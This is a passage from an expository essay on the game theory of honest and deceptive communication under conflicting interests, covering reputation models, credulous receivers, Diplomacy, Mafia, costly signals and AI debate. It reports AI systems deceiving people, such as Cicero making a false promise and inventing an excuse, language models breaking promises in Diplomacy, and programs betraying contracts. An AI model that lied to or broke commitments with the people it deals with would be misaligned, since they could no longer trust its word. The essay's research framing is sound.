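Saying "1" damages the adviser's reputation even when it is correct, and saying "0" restores it completely even when it is wrong. A good adviser whose information points to 1 must therefore weigh the present decision against her later influence. With these numbers, and if bad advisers care equally about both rounds, she will stop being honest when the second decision matters to her more than about twelve times as much as the first.

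However, the lie gets less useful as more good advisers tell it. The decision maker learns less from "0" once good advisers say it regardless of their information. Saying "1" also becomes less attractive to bad advisers, since it makes them look worse and changes the decision less. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first round conveys no information. Good advisers then lose their influence over the first decision without improving their reputation.

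This qualifies the fourth premise, since the good adviser and the decision maker want exactly the same thing. She lies because he suspects a conflict that doesn't exist, and if he knew that all advisers were good, she would have no reason to lie. Her incentive to lie also depends on what bad advisers want. If they wanted the decision maker to be wrong, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth would never make a good adviser look bad. And if the adviser's information were perfect, the decision maker could treat any false message as proof of bad motives, so an adviser who cared enough about later decisions would tell the truth.

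### Credulous receivers and inflated language

Except for some of Ettinger and Jehiel's subjects, all of these receivers draw the right conclusions from what they know. Credulous receivers undermine the second premise because they believe messages whether or not such messages are usually true. Kartik (2008) explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that Ottaviani and Squintani added such receivers to the Crawford–Sobel model in 2006. A claim is then no longer pure cheap talk, because some receivers act on its literal meaning. A sender who exaggerates too much risks getting far more than they want from a credulous receiver.

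The budget game shows how this leads to inflated language. Suppose that a share *c* of head offices are credulous, that the department can't tell which kind it is dealing with, and that there is no upper limit on what a project might need. If departments normally add *k* to their true needs, sophisticated head offices subtract *k*. A department with bias *b* then does best to add

*b* + (1 − *c*)*k*.

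In equilibrium this must equal *k*, so *k* = *b*/*c*. With a bias of 0.04, departments add 0.08 if half of head offices are credulous and 0.40 if only a tenth are. The fewer credulous receivers there are, the more the sender has to exaggerate to offset the discount that everyone else applies.

Sophisticated head offices work out the exact need, which they couldn't do when everyone was sophisticated. Credulous ones overpay by *b*/*c*. Averaged over both kinds, the department gets exactly *b* more than it needs, which is what it wanted. In this version, the same messages produce both full communication and systematic deception.

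Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed in 2007 that full revelation of this kind is possible when the sender's type has no upper limit. With a limit, senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate. In Kartik's equilibria, low types still reveal themselves through inflated claims, while high types share the highest messages. This result comes from a direct cost of lying, but Ottaviani and Squintani found a similar pattern with naive receivers when the conflict of interest was large enough.

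Even slight credulity may affect which equilibrium players reach. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in which there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver always believes the message. If higher messages always go with higher needs and higher budgets, only the most informative equilibrium of the budget game survives as these chances shrink to zero.

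### Where the peak holds and where it disappears

Adding credulous receivers to the single-round game with friends and enemies changes the results most when friends are rare. In this table, credulous receivers always follow the advice, and the rest respond as well as possible:

| Share of friends *p* | Successful lies if no receivers are credulous | If 30% are | If all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21% | 100% |
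| 0.5 | 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 30 percent of receivers are credulous, successful lies still peak at *p* = 0.7, but some lies also succeed under full conflict. Enemies then lie 70 percent of the time, because if they lied more often, sophisticated receivers would gain by doing the opposite of what enemies said. Once more than three sevenths of receivers are credulous, successful lies are more common under full conflict than at *p* = 0.7. If all receivers are credulous, the peak disappears and the number of successful lies equals the number of enemies.

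Head offices lose an average of *b*²/*c* to inflated budgets, and this loss also keeps growing as the conflict of interest grows. Real receivers seem to fall between the extremes. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer with five possible states. When the sender's bias was 2, theory allowed only babbling, yet receivers still trusted the messages more than they should have. But less information got through than when the bias was smaller, so they did respond to the conflict.

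Even when every receiver is rational, the peak holds for the number of lies that succeed, but not for the number of false messages or each enemy's willingness to lie. At *p* = 0.5, enemies can lie every time even though no one listens, making half of all messages false, compared with a quarter at *p* = 0.75. When Morris's bad advisers care ten times as much about the second decision as the first, they lie most when their reputation is either very good or very bad, because one message will hardly change it. When their reputation is in between, they are more likely to tell the truth to improve it.

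The chance that any given lie succeeds rises with the share of friends, so it doesn't peak in the middle either. It is highest for the last remaining enemy, when nearly everyone else is honest.

Compared with playing safe, lies do the most total harm where successful lies are most common, because each one leaves the receiver 0.7 worse off. Compared with a world in which everyone is honest, the receiver loses 0.3 on average at every *p* up to 0.7, and 1 − *p* above that. Below the threshold no lie succeeds, but the receiver also doesn't benefit from the friends' honest advice, and so loses as much on average as when successful lies are most common.

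The argument also needs some uncertainty about whether interests conflict on a particular occasion, which the original budget game lacks. In that game, the department can be vague without deceiving anyone, whatever its bias, so deception need not occur at all, let alone peak.

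## What changes with three or more players, or when the sides are hidden?

In a zero-sum game between two players, neither has a reason to tell the other anything useful. With a third player, two of them can gain at the third's expense, even though the payoffs still add up to zero.

### Dividing a pot among three

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each put 2 units into a pot. Each then votes in secret for a way to divide the 6 units. If at least two of them vote for the same division, it takes effect, and otherwise everyone takes back their 2 units. Before the vote, any two players can talk in private, but nothing they say is binding. The table gives each player's share minus the 2 units they put in:

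| Result | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two votes match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben split the pot evenly | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Ann takes 4 and Cara takes 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara split the pot evenly | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to zero. But Ann and Ben both gain from a move from the first row to the second, while a move from the second to the third helps Ann and hurts Ben. By Schelling's test, their relationship is mixed-motive, and the same is true of any other pair.

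Talk can now change what players earn. If nobody can talk, each player might choose a partner at random and vote to split the pot evenly with that partner. Two votes then match three quarters of the time, and each player averages 0. If only Ann and Ben can talk, they can agree to vote together and each get 1 every time.

The two-player proof fails here at its last step. With two players, the amounts that each could guarantee alone added up to zero, which left nothing for talk to change. In this game each player can guarantee only −2, because the other two can always vote to give that player nothing. The three guarantees add up to −6 while the payoffs add up to 0, so how the players divide the remaining 6 units depends on who agrees with whom.

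Now suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to an even split. Cara, who is about to lose 2, privately offers Ann 4 of the 6 units. Ann accepts and tells Ben their deal still stands. If Ben knew about the offer, he could propose an even split to Cara, who would prefer it because she would gain 1 instead of breaking even. Ann would then lose 2 instead of gaining 2, so the lie can be worth as much as 4 units to her.

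Ann's promise to Ben is self-committing only as long as Cara offers nothing better. Somebody can always make a better offer, because in any division at least one player gets a share that the other two could vote to divide between themselves. Ann's promise is also never self-signaling, because she wants Ben to believe it whether or not she plans to keep it. Ben has good reason to be wary, but if he trusts nobody he can't form a pair, and the others may well form one against him.

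### Seven players and one board

The board game Diplomacy works similarly. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centers, and a player who controls a majority of them wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all give orders to their units at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but no promise is binding and only one player can win outright.

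Programs that learn by self-play can in principle become unbeatable on average in a balanced two-player zero-sum game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that this isn't true of Diplomacy. A self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly against several people, even when players couldn't communicate, because it had not learned what people expect of an ally.

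Their own program, Cicero, built at Meta, combined a language model with a planner that predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's orders for the turn. The language model then wrote messages to fit those orders. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to make Cicero as honest as possible, but messages that fit its orders could also reveal an attack to the victim. They therefore added a filter that blocked messages likely to hurt Cicero's position. Cicero was supposed to avoid misstating its plans, but it could still hide them.

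The design also allowed broken promises. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message it sent or received, and played the latest version even if it contradicted earlier messages. The planner gave some weight to keeping its moves consistent with the conversation, but less than it assumed other players would. Messages about later turns were based on moves from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year might have little to do with what the planner later chose.

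In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 percent, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this after reading the transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain the false promise, because Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it made the promise. In another game, Cicero explained a ten-minute server failure by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Honest planning could not have prevented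 that lie, because Cicero planned only moves on the board.

Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which show what Cicero could do but not how often it did so. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, estimated the frequency from 24 new games with people, of which Cicero won 20. A program translated messages into promised moves and compared these with the orders that followed. By this count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other.

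These figures are rough because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. The program also checked only specific moves, so it missed betrayals of a general alliance and could easily miss a conditional promise like the one to England. Cicero may well have broken fewer small promises than people did while still betraying allies when it mattered.

The human players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They knew that a program was playing, which may have made them suspicious. They also reported lying more to Cicero, in about 5 percent of their messages to it and 2 percent of their messages to each other. They caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

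Cicero doesn't seem to have owed its victories to its way with words. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three could talk and four could not. Some talkers used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions gained an average of 0.2 supply centers over random messages, which could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. (Talk may matter more against people, who respond to it differently.)

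General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, followed four of them through eight games each and used another model to identify promises and check whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises. These are shares of promises rather than of all messages, so they can't be compared with Cicero's rates.

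The models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but only 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understood which promises would disadvantage them most. But incompetence could explain part of the difference, because language models often made mistakes in orders to support another unit, while staying out of a fight takes no skill.

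### A town that can't tell friends from enemies

In Diplomacy, every player is both a rival and a possible ally. The party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, has two teams with strictly opposed interests. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another. The rest are citizens, who know only their own role. Each day, all the players talk and then vote to eliminate someone, whose role becomes public. Each night, the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia before it eliminates them.

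If the members of each team could share everything they knew, each team would act like a single player, and talk between the teams would again be worthless. Bakhtin and colleagues make this point about the team video game Dota 2. Citizens can't pool what they know because they don't know who the other citizens are. In a nine-player game with two mafia members, a citizen listening to another player has a 75 percent chance of hearing from a fellow citizen, the same odds as in one row of the earlier friend-or-enemy example. If only citizens are eliminated, the chance falls to 67 percent when seven players remain and 50 percent when five remain.

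Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, worked out the best strategies for a version of the game with no special roles. The citizens' best strategy is to eliminate someone at random. Every player announces a number at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the total by the number of players determines whom to vote for. The result is random if at least one citizen chooses a number at random, and the citizens can enforce that result as long as they have a majority.

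The citizens can't do better, because the mafia can defeat any cleverer scheme by acting exactly as citizens would. This assumes that nobody gives themselves away, for example by blushing or stumbling over an alibi. Talk then can't reveal who is in the mafia, but it still helps the citizens coordinate their votes, which would otherwise scatter while the mafia voted together.

The mafia's chance of winning then depends only on the numbers. Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be that chance with *n* players, of whom *m* are in the mafia. The vote removes a citizen with probability (*n* − *m*)/*n* and a mafia member with probability *m*/*n*, and the mafia then removes a citizen, so

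*w*(*n*, *m*) = (*n* − *m*)/*n* × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + *m*/*n* × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

This formula, from Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives the following chances:

| Players | Mafia wins with one member | Mafia wins with two members |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 87% |
| 7 | 46% | 77% |
| 9 | 41% | 70% |

With four players, one of them a mafia member, the mafia's chance of winning is only 37.5 percent, slightly lower than it would be with five more citizens. When the number of players is even, the game can come down to one citizen and one mafia member, and their tied vote gives the citizen a last chance to win.

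Braverman and colleagues found that in large games, the two sides are evenly matched when the mafia's size is proportional to the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the sides were even at about 0.643 times the square root, or 64 mafia members among 10,000 players. The square root arises because citizens can die by day or by night, but mafia members only by day. By Migdał's approximation, half of the mafia should remain when a quarter of the players are left. A mafia of 64 among 10,000 therefore shrinks to about 6 among 100 and 1 among 4, so the outcome is still open near the end. A mafia of 640 would have a majority well before only 100 players were left.

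In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) argued that the theorem behind this result doesn't support it. But Yao fixes the number of players and varies the size of the mafia, while the theorem applies to games that are large enough for a given ratio. Yao's alternative upper bound is also wrong for some small games. With one mafia member among three players, it limits the mafia's chance of winning to 58 percent, but the true chance is two thirds.

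### What a detective adds

The game changes greatly if one citizen is a detective, who secretly learns one player's role each night. Braverman and colleagues showed that the mafia must then make up a fixed fraction of all players to have a comparable chance of winning. With enough detectives, the citizens are nearly sure to beat any mafia that makes up less than half of the players.

Against a large mafia, the detective should look for innocent players to organize rather than expose mafia members. A detective who exposes them will probably die after finding no more than half, and the remaining half can still win. Suppose a game has 10,000 players, 100 of them mafia, and the mafia would be favored without a detective. The detective investigates quietly for 1,000 nights, with at most about a 20 percent chance of dying first, then privately sends a list of several hundred confirmed citizens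 to everyone on it. These citizens outnumber the mafia and can vote as a bloc in secret ballots, much as the mafia acts together at night.

The people on the list still need to know that it is genuine, since any mafia member could send a false one. The detective therefore asks to be eliminated. The vote reveals the detective's role, which turns the list from cheap talk into verified evidence. If several players claim to be the detective, the citizens eliminate all of them, so a mafia member gains nothing by making the claim. The plan requires private messages and anonymous votes, which an in-person game may not have.

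Secrecy also matters because citizens can't share information publicly with their allies without also giving it to their enemies. If a detective announced their role on the first day, the mafia would kill them that night.

### Impostors who seldom lie outright

The video game Among Us has a similar structure. Crewmates try to finish tasks, while impostors kill them and try to avoid being voted out at meetings. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games in which copies of the language model Llama 3.2 played every role. The games had four to eight players in 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Players could see who was in the same room, so ordinary crewmates had something to report, unlike in plain Mafia.

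Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive statements into three kinds. Equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, made up 91.2 percent of them. False statements made up 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent, and the rest could not be classified. Impostors won more often than crewmates, but none of the three kinds of deception predicted the winner.

Equivocation was more common in games where the players voted more people out, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure. But games with more votes also have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind, so I wouldn't rely much on this correlation. The 91.2 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because Gemini labeled equivocation as the main form of deception among crewmates too. Crewmates had no killings to hide, so Gemini may often have counted ordinary vagueness as deception. Its labels matched those of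 human judges on 86 percent of a small sample, but that doesn't show whether the vague statements were meant to mislead.

The impostors seem to have mostly sounded like crewmates, which is close to the recommended strategy in the theory of Mafia. About 98 percent of all statements were suggestions or requests, such as proposals about where to look next. An impostor can make these without saying anything false, while an invented alibi could contradict what someone saw. The study used only one model, and a more capable one might lie more often or more successfully.

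Talk can affect who wins. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to make Werewolf speeches more persuasive. The win rate rose from 17.5 to 22.6 percent for villagers and from 79.0 to 82.1 percent for werewolves.

### Zero-sum for whom?

All of these games can be called zero-sum, but a single listener faces a different problem in each:

| Game | Who may be speaking | When a listener can gain by believing |
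|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | An opponent | Never, in equilibrium |
| Two teams that share all their information | A known teammate or a known opponent | When a teammate speaks |
| Diplomacy | A rival who may also be an ally | While the alliance suits both players |
| Mafia, Werewolf or Among Us, for a citizen or crewmate | A friend or an enemy | When friends are common enough and know something |

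In Diplomacy, every pair of players has mixed motives. In Mafia, two players on the same side want the same outcome, while a citizen and a mafia member want opposite ones. The game is mixed-motive only from the viewpoint of a citizen who can't tell whether another player is on their side. Mafia members know who is on each side, so they can lie to citizens about which side they are on, but citizens can't do the same to them.

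Adding players doesn't automatically make talk useful. Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play alone was enough to produce superhuman programs for multiplayer poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Even two strict opponents may have good reason to talk if they are addressing someone else, as rival advisers do before a judge.

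## What can make honesty pay despite a conflict of interest?

Cheap talk doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, the receiver can't check it, and a sender in a single encounter faces no later consequences for lying. Changing any of these conditions can give a sender a reason to be honest with someone whose interests differ. Someone usually has to give something up to make the change, often the honest sender.

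### Charging for lies

Lying can hurt the speaker because an auditor may catch it, falsifying accounts takes work, or the speaker dislikes doing it. Kartik adds a loss from lying to the Crawford–Sobel model. In the budget game, suppose a department that needs *t* and claims to need *m* loses an extra *k*(*m* − *t*)², where a larger *k* means a greater loss from the same lie.

Almost every department still exaggerates, yet head office can work out most of the needs exactly. To see why, suppose that higher needs always go with higher claims, so that head office can infer the need from the claim. A department that raises its claim enough to pass for one needing slightly more, say *d* more, gets a budget closer to its ideal, which is worth about 2*bd*. The bigger lie costs it 2*k*(*m* − *t*) times the increase in the claim. The two balance if claims rise with needs at the rate

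*b* / (*k*(*m* − *t*)).

A department that needs nothing admits it, and from there this rate determines all the other claims. With a bias of 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and *k* = 1, the result is:

| True need | Claim | Budget granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.66 | 1 | 0.83 |

Honesty would backfire here, as it would for the sellers who all inflated their quality scores, because a department that needed 0.50 and said so would look like one that needed 0.28. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their employers do business with the companies they rate.

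Departments that need more than 0.66 cannot exaggerate any further, so they all make the same claim and get the same budget.

Both sides gain from the cost of lying in this example. Head office's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.003, and the department's falls from 0.146 to 0.108, of which 0.042 is the cost of its own exaggerations. Head office also does much better than it would by letting the department set the budget, which would give it a loss of *b*², or 0.0625. With cheap talk, by contrast, head office does better by delegating whenever talk can convey any information.

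The remedy fails when the penalty for lying is too small relative to the conflict of interest. Some information gets through only if *b* is less than *k* + 1/4. With *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, every department claims to need 1 and head office grants each 0.5. The departments lose an average of 0.067 to the penalty for lies that nobody believes, which leaves them worse off than if they could babble without penalty.

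### Signals that cost something even when true

In Spence's example, able workers studied for a year and a half to show employers their ability. One year would have been just enough to deter the less able workers from doing the same, because it would have cost them the whole raise of 1. Able workers would accept up to two years. Any amount in between can be an equilibrium, and all of it is wasted because this schooling teaches nothing useful.

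The waste can outweigh what the signal achieves. Suppose 60 percent of workers are able. If nobody studied, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.6, while an able worker who studies for a year nets only 1.5. Everyone would be better off without the signal, but if one able worker gave it up alone, employers would assume that worker was less able.

Biologists have faced the same problem in explaining honest signals between animals. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that full honesty could require signals so costly that both sides would be better off if the signals had never evolved. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) proposed that animals may instead settle for partial honesty, which requires less costly signals.

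The standard illustration is John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can beg a parent for food. Suppose the food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.4 to a healthy one, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it away. Because they share half their genes, each counts half of the other's gains and losses as its own. The parent therefore wants to feed a needy child, because the 0.4 it gains through the child exceeds the 0.3 it loses, but not a healthy one, through whom it gains only 0.2. A healthy child still wants the food, since it gains 0.4 and counts only 0.15 of the parent's loss, for a net gain of 0.25. Begging must therefore reduce the child's payoff by at least 0.25 to deter healthy children.

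Now suppose that begging reduces a child's payoff by only 0.1 and that a quarter of children are needy. In the partly honest equilibrium, needy children always beg and healthy ones beg one time in three. Half of the beggars are then needy, which makes the parent indifferent about feeding them. The parent feeds 40 percent of them, so a healthy child that begs expects to gain 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 from food, exactly what it loses by begging. Begging still raises the parent's estimate of the chance that the child is needy from 25 to 50 percent.

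Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution from 1,000 starting populations in each of 1,000 random versions of this game, all of which had full honesty as an equilibrium. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting population evolved to full honesty. Partial honesty evolved considerably more often in the games that allowed it, and it also did better when children could choose between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, reached a similar conclusion about Spence's model. People also seem able to reach partial honesty, since Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, found partial communication in the laboratory when signals cost too little to align the players' interests.

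Partial honesty becomes less useful as the signal's cost falls. If begging cost 0.01, healthy children would still beg one time in three, but the parent would feed only 4 percent of beggars. Kane and Zollman found that partial honesty also evolved less easily when the cost was close to zero.

Signals can be honest without being a burden to produce if liars are punished. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, compare the peacock's tail with the black bib that shows a male sparrow's fighting ability. A bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack a weak bird with a large one. They can test a rival's strength by starting a fight, whereas a peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before mating, so the tail itself has to be a burden. An honest sparrow may also be attacked if its bib is misread, which Lachmann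 and colleagues expect to favor precise signals.

### Evidence that a sender can hide but not fake

In the earlier photograph example, the receiver could tell where the prize was even when the sender kept quiet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the same reasoning works when there are many possible facts. Suppose the department can prove its need or stay silent, and always wants as much money as possible. If every department stayed silent, head office would grant the average of 0.5. Departments that need more than 0.5 would then prove it. The average need of those still silent would be 0.25, so departments that need more than 0.25 would prove theirs too. This continues until only a department that needs nothing has no reason to speak, so head office takes silence to mean that the department needs nothing. Economists call this process unraveling.

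Head office can treat vague evidence the same way. If a department proves only that its need is between 0.3 and 0.6, head office grants 0.3, assuming that a department with a higher need would have proved it.

Kartik accounts for both this result and babbling in one model. He assumes that the department can stay silent without penalty and always wants more money. When the penalty for lying is close to zero, all departments claim to need 1 and head office learns nothing. Claims approach the truth as the penalty becomes prohibitive.

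Unraveling stops early if a department might be silent for an innocent reason. Suppose that half of all departments have no proof to show, and head office can't tell which. It should then grant a silent department about 0.41, and any department that can prove a lower need will hide it. Costly proof has a similar effect. If proving a need costs 0.1, departments that need less than 0.2 stay silent and get 0.1. Unraveling also requires head office to be suspicious enough of silence. If it treats silence as uninformative and grants 0.5, half of the departments will conceal their needs.

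### Advisers who can check each other

If two advisers both know the facts and report at the same time, the receiver can compare their reports. If the reports agree, the receiver acts on them, and if they differ, the receiver does something both advisers would hate. Neither adviser can then gain by lying if the other tells the truth. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust. If advisers sometimes make honest mistakes, a disagreement doesn't prove that anyone lied. When the decision is on a single scale and the advisers' biases are large, even rare mistakes rule out full honesty.

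In 2002, Marco Battaglini found a better method for decisions with more than one part. Suppose a city must decide how much to spend on roads and schools. The roads department wants 0.2 more for roads than the city does but agrees about schools, while the schools department wants more for schools but agrees about roads. The city can therefore ask each department about the other's budget.

If schools need 0.3, the roads department does best to say so. The roads budget depends on what the schools department reports, so it ends up 0.2 from the roads department's ideal whatever that department says about schools. Saying 0.4 would add an error in the schools budget and leave the overall outcome 0.22 from its ideal. Battaglini proved that a division of questions like this one works for almost any pair of biases. It fails if the biases point along the same line, for example if both departments want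 more for roads and nothing else.

The method also assumes that any two answers can both be true. If the combined needs of roads and schools can't exceed a fixed total, the roads department may understate the schools' need so that a larger roads budget is possible. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi proved that such limits can rule out robust full honesty.

### Rivals before a judge

The two departments wanted different things but weren't direct opponents. In the earlier courtroom example, 30 percent of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor wanted every defendant convicted, and the judge convicted anyone who was at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. This version adds a defense lawyer who wants every defendant acquitted, and both lawyers know the truth.

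If the lawyers can only talk, they can't help the judge. Given how the judge responds to each pair of statements, the lawyers play a zero-sum game over the chance of conviction. Neither cares whether the defendant is guilty, so they play the same game in either case. A zero-sum game has only one value, which means guilty and innocent defendants must face the same chance of conviction. The judge therefore can't do better than to acquit everyone, which is correct 70 percent of the time.

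Ravindran and Cui (2022) get the opposite result under different rules in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. Their senders commit to investigations before anyone knows the results, and the receiver sees each investigation's design and result. This is persuasion under commitment, as in the original prosecutor example, rather than cheap talk.

Either lawyer could order an investigation that settles every case, and the judge would then convict 30 percent of defendants. Since one lawyer's gain is the other's loss, the conviction rate must be 30 percent in any equilibrium. If the defense orders an investigation that clears half of the innocent defendants and reveals nothing about the rest, the prosecutor can add a test that implicates all of the guilty and six sevenths of the remaining innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, just as if the defense had done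 nothing. If the defense clears 90 percent of the innocent, the judge convicts everyone else, or 37 percent of defendants, even if the prosecutor does nothing. Unless the prosecutor already reveals everything, the defense can keep convictions down to 30 percent only by clearing every innocent defendant, which also shows the judge who is guilty.

Ravindran and Cui prove that when the truth is one of only two possibilities, every equilibrium reveals it as long as the senders care at all about what the receiver learns. With more possibilities and a finite number of actions, the receiver learns enough to choose the best action, except in cases that depend on exact ties. These results require the senders to have a wide enough choice of investigations. If they have only a few to choose from, adding a rival can reduce what the receiver learns.

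These results bear on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides who wins. Ravindran and Cui's theorem would apply only if the debaters had to choose their tests in advance and show the judge every result. Debaters who can only make assertions are like the talking lawyers, and competition doesn't make them honest.

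A debate falls between these cases when the judge can check some statements, such as a quotation or a step in a proof. Rivalry should help there, because one debater can show what the other hides, so the judge doesn't have to draw the right conclusion from silence. This works only if both debaters have access to the evidence and the judge can understand it.

### Advice from someone you will meet again

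A receiver who can't check a message at the time may still discover the truth later. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) consider a salesperson who repeatedly offers a customer new products. In one version, two products in three are bad. The seller gets 1 for each sale, and the buyer gets 1 for buying a good product or refusing a bad one. In a single encounter, the buyer ignores the seller and never buys, so the seller gets 0 and the buyer averages 2/3. If the seller told the truth and the buyer believed it, the seller would average 1/3 and the buyer 1.

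The buyer can threaten never to listen again after a single lie. A lie about a bad product earns the seller 1 now but loses an average of 1/3 in every later encounter. If each encounter leads to another with probability *δ*, the seller can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later encounters, and so does at least as well by being honest when *δ* is at least 3/4. A model in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* similarly shows that low-cost honest signals can evolve between animals with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly.

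But carrying out the threat would also hurt the buyer, whose average payoff would fall from 1 to 2/3. After a lie, both would gain by agreeing to start afresh, and a seller who expects this has little to fear. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for agreements in which the players would never both prefer to skip a punishment and return to another part of the agreement. To punish the seller credibly, the buyer must do at least as well during the punishment as normally. That is impossible if the buyer normally gets the maximum of 1, because the buyer can keep getting 1 only by continuing to believe an honest seller.

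The buyer can solve this by accepting a lower payoff in normal play. Suppose the buyer normally buys a share *q* of the products that the seller honestly calls bad. The buyer then averages 1 − 2*q*/3 and the seller 1/3 + 2*q*/3. To punish the seller, the buyer can refuse all products the seller calls bad and a share *r* of those the seller calls good. This gives the buyer 1 − *r*/3, which is at least the normal payoff as long as *r* is no more than 2*q*. If *r* is 2*q*, a seller who calls everything good during the punishment gets 1 − 2*q*, which is less than the seller's normal payoff only if *q* is more than 1/4.

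The buyer must therefore knowingly buy more than a quarter of the bad products, and averages less than 5/6. Alternatively, the seller can call that share of bad products good while the buyer pretends to believe it. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove more generally that when interests conflict, the receiver's best outcome doesn't survive renegotiation, even if both players care almost as much about the future as the present.

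This argument matters less if the receiver can't renegotiate, for example because a firm's rules ban any supplier caught lying. Every version of the threat depends on the receiver finding out the truth, and the threat may not deter a sender who has built up trust in order to exploit it once, when the stakes are high enough.

### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested punishment among programs that negotiated without ordinary language. The programs offered each other contracts for the next turn that either promised peace or specified every move for both sides. When contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical programs that couldn't.

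Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their contracts. Programs that assumed their partners would keep their word, and chose their best move accordingly, won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their own.

When a program broke a contract, some others refused to deal with it for the rest of the game. This reduced the advantage of breaking contracts and sometimes reversed it. Other programs went further and chose moves that raised their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. When these punishers were in the majority, they won more often than programs that regularly broke contracts.

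A more careful contract breaker could still come out slightly ahead. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to play against six punishers by adjusting two thresholds. It kept its word until the immediate gain from a betrayal was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively:

| | Peace contracts | Contracts for exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
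| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over punishers | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore made breaking commitments rare but not unprofitable. It also has the weakness Kivinen and Kuzmics identify, because punishing an offender can reduce the punisher's own chance of winning. The punishers in these games followed a fixed rule, but Kramár and colleagues warn that programs that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

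## What do agents learn to say when trained from scratch by reward?

The proof that talk is useless between two opponents applies only at equilibrium. Opponents who are still learning may inform or deceive each other.

### Strategies that never settle

Suppose large populations of senders and receivers play the opposed version of the prize game. Each sender either always names the true side or always names the wrong one, and each receiver either always follows the message or always does the opposite. Strategies that earn more become more common, at a rate proportional to their advantage. Biologists call this the replicator dynamic. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) point out that others have derived it from reinforcement learning.

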